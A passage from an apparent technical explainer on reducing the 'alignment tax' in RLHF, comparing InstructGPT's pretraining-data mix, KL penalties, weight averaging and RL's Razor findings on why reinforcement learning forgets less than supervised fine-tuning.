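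They also used a mix with 10% pretraining text in the SFT stage before PPO. Of the 0%, 10% and 50% mixes they tried, 10% gave the best human ratings after PPO, but the differences were small.

### Why a larger KL penalty was not enough

The KL penalty already keeps the policy near an earlier model, so a larger β might make the pretraining data unnecessary. Ouyang and colleagues tested both options on their 1.3-billion-parameter model.

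They first varied γ and found that values of 20 or more restored the lost performance on SQuADv2 and DROP. The reward model's score on held-out prompts fell as γ rose, but in some range the benchmarks recovered while the score dropped only slightly. Human ratings hardly depended on the exact value. A γ of 27.8 worked for all three model sizes.

They then set γ to zero and raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The reward fell sharply, and neither benchmark fully recovered. The reference model in this experiment was GPT-3, so the penalty pulled the policy towards the model whose skills they wanted to restore. The results were similar with the SFT model as the reference.

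The penalty fails here because it covers only the policy's responses to the training prompts. Two policies that respond identically to every customer prompt have the same KL penalty, whatever the value of β, even if only one of them can still translate French. More than 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English, and in a sample that labellers sorted by type, only 2.6% of prompts asked questions about a supplied text. The penalty still gives other skills some indirect protection, because the same parameters serve many tasks. But a large β also makes the policy answer customers much as GPT-3 would, which the training was supposed to change.

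The pretraining term can be written as a KL divergence too:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\log\pi(z)\big] = -H(D) - \mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,\pi)$$

H(D) is the entropy of the pretraining data and does not depend on the policy, so raising the term lowers the divergence between the pretraining data and the policy. This divergence is computed over different text from the divergence in PPO's penalty, and in the opposite direction.

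The direction of the divergence matters. Suppose a text has two equally likely continuations and the policy stops producing one of them. The divergence PPO uses, with the policy first, is log 2, or about 0.69. With the data first, it is infinite, because the policy gives no probability to something that occurs half the time. PPO's penalty therefore strongly discourages text the reference model would not write, while the pretraining term strongly discourages losing continuations that occur in the data.

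The evidence for this comparison is fairly narrow because it comes from the smallest model, and the team tuned γ on the same two benchmarks it used to show the recovery. HellaSwag and translation are a fairer test. At 175 billion parameters, PPO-ptx beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag and recovered about three quarters of the drop in translation performance.

Developers who add the pretraining term still need the KL penalty. With the pretraining mix, human ratings were best at a β of 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. The mix did make the results less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, every run with a learning rate above about 8 × 10⁻⁶ diverged in the team's search on the two smaller models.

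### What remained, and what got worse

Ouyang and colleagues list DROP, SQuADv2 and translation as the tasks where PPO-ptx still trailed GPT-3. The largest PPO-ptx model trailed on SQuADv2 only when the prompt had no worked examples.

| Without worked examples, 175 billion parameters | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

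The DROP score barely recovered. Since the SFT model scored only 15.8 in this setting, most of that gap probably comes from learning to answer in a different style, which the pretraining term does little to reverse.

The protection also weakens with longer training. When the team trained the smallest model for twice as long, with three random seeds, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them. The extra training brought no benefit that made up for the decline.

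Mixing pretraining data into PPO restores the pretrained model's faults along with its skills. An automatic judge rated 75% of the largest PPO model's answers on the TruthfulQA benchmark as both true and informative, compared with 69% for the version trained with the pretraining mix (PPO-ptx) and 25% for GPT-3. In human evaluations, the smallest PPO-ptx model was slightly less truthful than GPT-3, while the other PPO models were all more truthful. Labellers mostly liked PPO and PPO-ptx equally well, though they rated the larger PPO-ptx models slightly lower on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues suggest removing toxic text from the pretraining mix or adding synthetic instructions to it.

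Mixing in pretraining data did, however, reduce social bias in the largest model on one test. The test gives the model two versions of a sentence, one of which fits a stereotype, and measures how evenly it divides its probability between them. Plain PPO had made the split less even than GPT-3's, and PPO-ptx brought it back almost exactly to GPT-3's level.

### What it costs

Eight pretraining examples per response doubled the training time. With four, the policy often got steadily worse at predicting pretraining text during the run, so it was still forgetting. With 32, human ratings looked better in early tests, but training took several times as long.

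OpenAI had ample compute for this. The whole PPO-ptx run for the largest model used less than 2% of the compute that had gone into pretraining GPT-3. Finding enough compute is harder for a small team that has to repeat the run many times to find good settings, and γ is one more setting to tune.

Getting the data can be a bigger obstacle, because many developers release a model's parameters but not the text they trained it on. Users can mix in another large text collection, but they can't be sure it covers the same skills.

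### Larger models at Anthropic

Mixing in pretraining data is worthwhile only if RLHF would otherwise make the model worse at other tasks. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the effect of RLHF depends on model size. Small models had a severe "alignment tax", performing worse after RLHF on a wide range of tests. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters performed better after RLHF when the prompt had no worked examples, and as well as before when it did. The team called this an "alignment bonus". RLHF also improved the programming ability of models that had first been fine-tuned on code.

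The pattern suggests that RLHF taught the larger models little that was new. Worked examples show a pretrained model what kind of answer to give, and a model trained to follow instructions can work that out from the question alone. The RLHF models lost their advantage once the pretrained models were also given examples.

In InstructGPT, by contrast, the largest model lost the most. Differences in the benchmarks could explain part of this. InstructGPT's PPO model gained on RTE but lost heavily on SQuADv2, a reading comprehension test, so the choice of benchmarks can determine whether a team reports an overall gain or loss. The two laboratories also used different pretrained models, preference data and PPO settings. The Anthropic result shows that a large model can go through RLHF without losing general skills, but other developers can't assume the same of their own models without testing them.

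An earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), found that modest interventions did not harm the performance of large models. Lin and colleagues point out that this finding concerned prompting, which does not change the model's parameters and so could not make it forget.

The alignment tax depends on the reward as well as the size of the model. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes PPO with a hand-designed reward that accounts for relevance and varies with the type of query. Removing any one component of this reward made the alignment tax worse on SuperNI, a large collection of language tasks. A reward that suits open-ended chat may favour long answers even when a task calls for one word, and adding pretraining text does not correct that.

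### Averaging the weights instead

Lin and colleagues spent most of their 2023 study comparing ways to reduce the alignment tax. They chose OpenLLaMA 3B partly because its pretraining data are public. They first trained it to follow instructions, then used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data for preference training. They measured the tax against the instruction-tuned model, not the pretrained one, so it excludes losses from SFT.

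Their main experiments used rejection sampling instead of PPO. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, and the team fine-tuned it on the response the reward model scored highest for each prompt. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation steadily got worse, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

They compared several remedies that need no pretraining data:

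- stopping early;
- penalising changes to the parameters;
- LoRA, which restricts training to a small set of added parameters;
- distillation, which penalises differences from the original model's outputs;
- averaging the model's parameters before and after preference training.

All of them reduced the tax, and all of them gave up some reward. Averaging offered the best trade-off almost everywhere. It takes one line of arithmetic after training has finished:

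$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

If a parameter was 0.30 before preference training and 0.50 after, α = 0.2 gives 0.34. A developer can try many values of α on one finished model, but each new γ requires another PPO run.

The team recommends α = 0.2 and reports that it reduces the tax without hurting alignment. Under this formula, that value would keep only a fifth of the change that preference training made. That seems too little to be enough, so the team may have defined α the other way round in its experiments. Anyone who uses the method should test several values.

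To explain why averaging works, Lin and colleagues analyse a simple classifier that relies on many weak features, each of which sometimes fails. If two models have learned similar tasks from n features each, with none in common, their average is as accurate as one model with 2n features. Averaging doesn't help if the models use the same features or if the tasks are unrelated.

The early layers of a language model probably represent things that most tasks need, such as the meanings of words, so the theory predicts that averaging should help most there. The team divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the first block improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, rather than trading one for the other. The same happened with models trained by DPO and PPO. These results support the prediction well, although the theory is about linear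 classifiers and so is little help in estimating how large the effect should be in a language model.

They then gave each block its own α. They chose the three values so that the averaged model would be likely to produce the fully trained model's high-reward responses, and kept the mean of the values fixed. The next table shows the effect on two public 7-billion-parameter chat models, with GPT-4 as the judge for the win rates.

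| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1 → 9.3 | 37.5 → 38.9 | 66.3 → 66.6 | 36.6 → 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 → 11.5 | 41.2 → 42.5 | 66.3 → 66.4 | 38.1 → 38.7 |

Every number rose, but most of the gains are small, and the changes in win rate could be noise. The first of these models was trained with DPO, so the table shows that averaging works outside reinforcement learning but doesn't show that it can replace PPO-ptx.

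### Averaging against pretraining data

Lin and colleagues also compared averaging with a form of InstructGPT's remedy, mixing up to four times as much pretraining text as preference-training text into each batch. Mixing did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. They suggest that the pretraining text they mixed in covered too few skills. Four times their 400 million tokens is 1.6 billion, about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the pretraining data.

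Coverage can't be the whole explanation, because InstructGPT's sample was presumably also a small part of GPT-3's data and restored most of the performance lost during PPO. The extra text was also weighted differently. Ouyang and colleagues used eight times as much text and multiplied its gradient by 27.8, while Lin and colleagues changed only the amount. Lin and colleagues also tested the mix while fine-tuning on responses collected from an earlier run, so the model was not generating its own training data as it would in PPO. Their result is a reason to try averaging first, especially when the pretraining data are unavailable, but they didn't test PPO-ptx directly.

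They did use PPO to compare averaging with the KL penalty, at β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging preserved more skill at the same reward. This result, from a different research group using a different model, agrees with OpenAI's finding that raising β is a poor remedy.

A team already running PPO can also combine the two methods, since averaging happens after training. Some runs may need neither, since Ivison and colleagues' PPO models kept their factual knowledge without a pretraining mix. A short run with a strong KL penalty may cause too little forgetting to need a remedy.

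### Reinforcement learning that forgets little

More recent work casts doubt on whether reinforcement learning is the main cause of forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, using GRPO for reinforcement learning. They set the reward to 1 for success and 0 for failure, and used no KL penalty or pretraining data mix.

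They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task. They tested older skills with six benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval. With GRPO, these scores stayed almost flat as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task but lowered the benchmark scores much more, and the drop was largest when the new task was mathematics.

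Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model predicted the forgetting. They computed it on prompts from the new task, so measuring it requires no data about the old skills. In the language model experiments, it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

To study this more closely, they built a small image task. They first trained a network to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it only to tell odd digits from even ones, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even image. Here the divergence explained 96% of the loss on clothing. The size of the change in the parameters explained between 34% and 58%, depending on how they measured it, which may be why penalising parameter changes did relatively poorly in Lin and colleagues' tests.

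Reinforcement learning moves the model less because it learns from the model's own responses. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one way 30% of the time, correctly in another way 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Keeping only its correct answers gives a mix of 75% and 25%, at a KL divergence of log 2.5, or 0.92, from the starting point. No policy that is always right can be closer. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use the second way gives the same accuracy at a divergence of log 10, or 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training that rewards only correct answers ends at the always-right policy closest to the starting point.

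Two further experiments support this explanation. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers, and so did not penalise wrong ones, caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. In the image task, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the team chose the correct labels closest to what the network already predicted. Forgetting therefore depends more on how far the training data are from the model's current behaviour than on the training algorithm.

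### Why InstructGPT still forgot

InstructGPT's results don't fit this pattern easily. With worked examples in the prompt, its largest PPO model scored far below the SFT model on SQuADv2, DROP and translation, so reinforcement learning seems to have caused more forgetting than supervised training did. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the PPO model had also been through a round of SFT. The type of reward is probably the more important difference. A reward of 1 or 0 stops changing the policy once it solves every problem, but a learned reward model can keep giving higher scores to longer or more elaborate answers, so the policy keeps changing.

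OpenAI's experiment with β fits less well with the idea that divergence on the training prompts determines forgetting. A hundredfold increase in β should have kept that divergence small, yet the lost skills did not fully return. Even if the divergence predicts forgetting across many ordinary runs, penalising it may not prevent forgetting, because the policy can stay close to the original model on the training prompts while changing elsewhere. This is consistent with the language model results, in which the divergence left 29% of the variation in forgetting unexplained. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why a large shift on one task disrupts others, or whether the relationship between divergence and forgetting holds in the largest models.

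The need for a pretraining mix therefore seems to depend on the reward. Training against automatic checks puts less pressure on a policy to drift, and the *RL's Razor* models kept most of their skills without a pretraining mix. Newer work with learned reward models still reports losses in ability, such as lower MMLU scores in Hou and colleagues' tests and weaker scientific reasoning in *Rufus-Air*.
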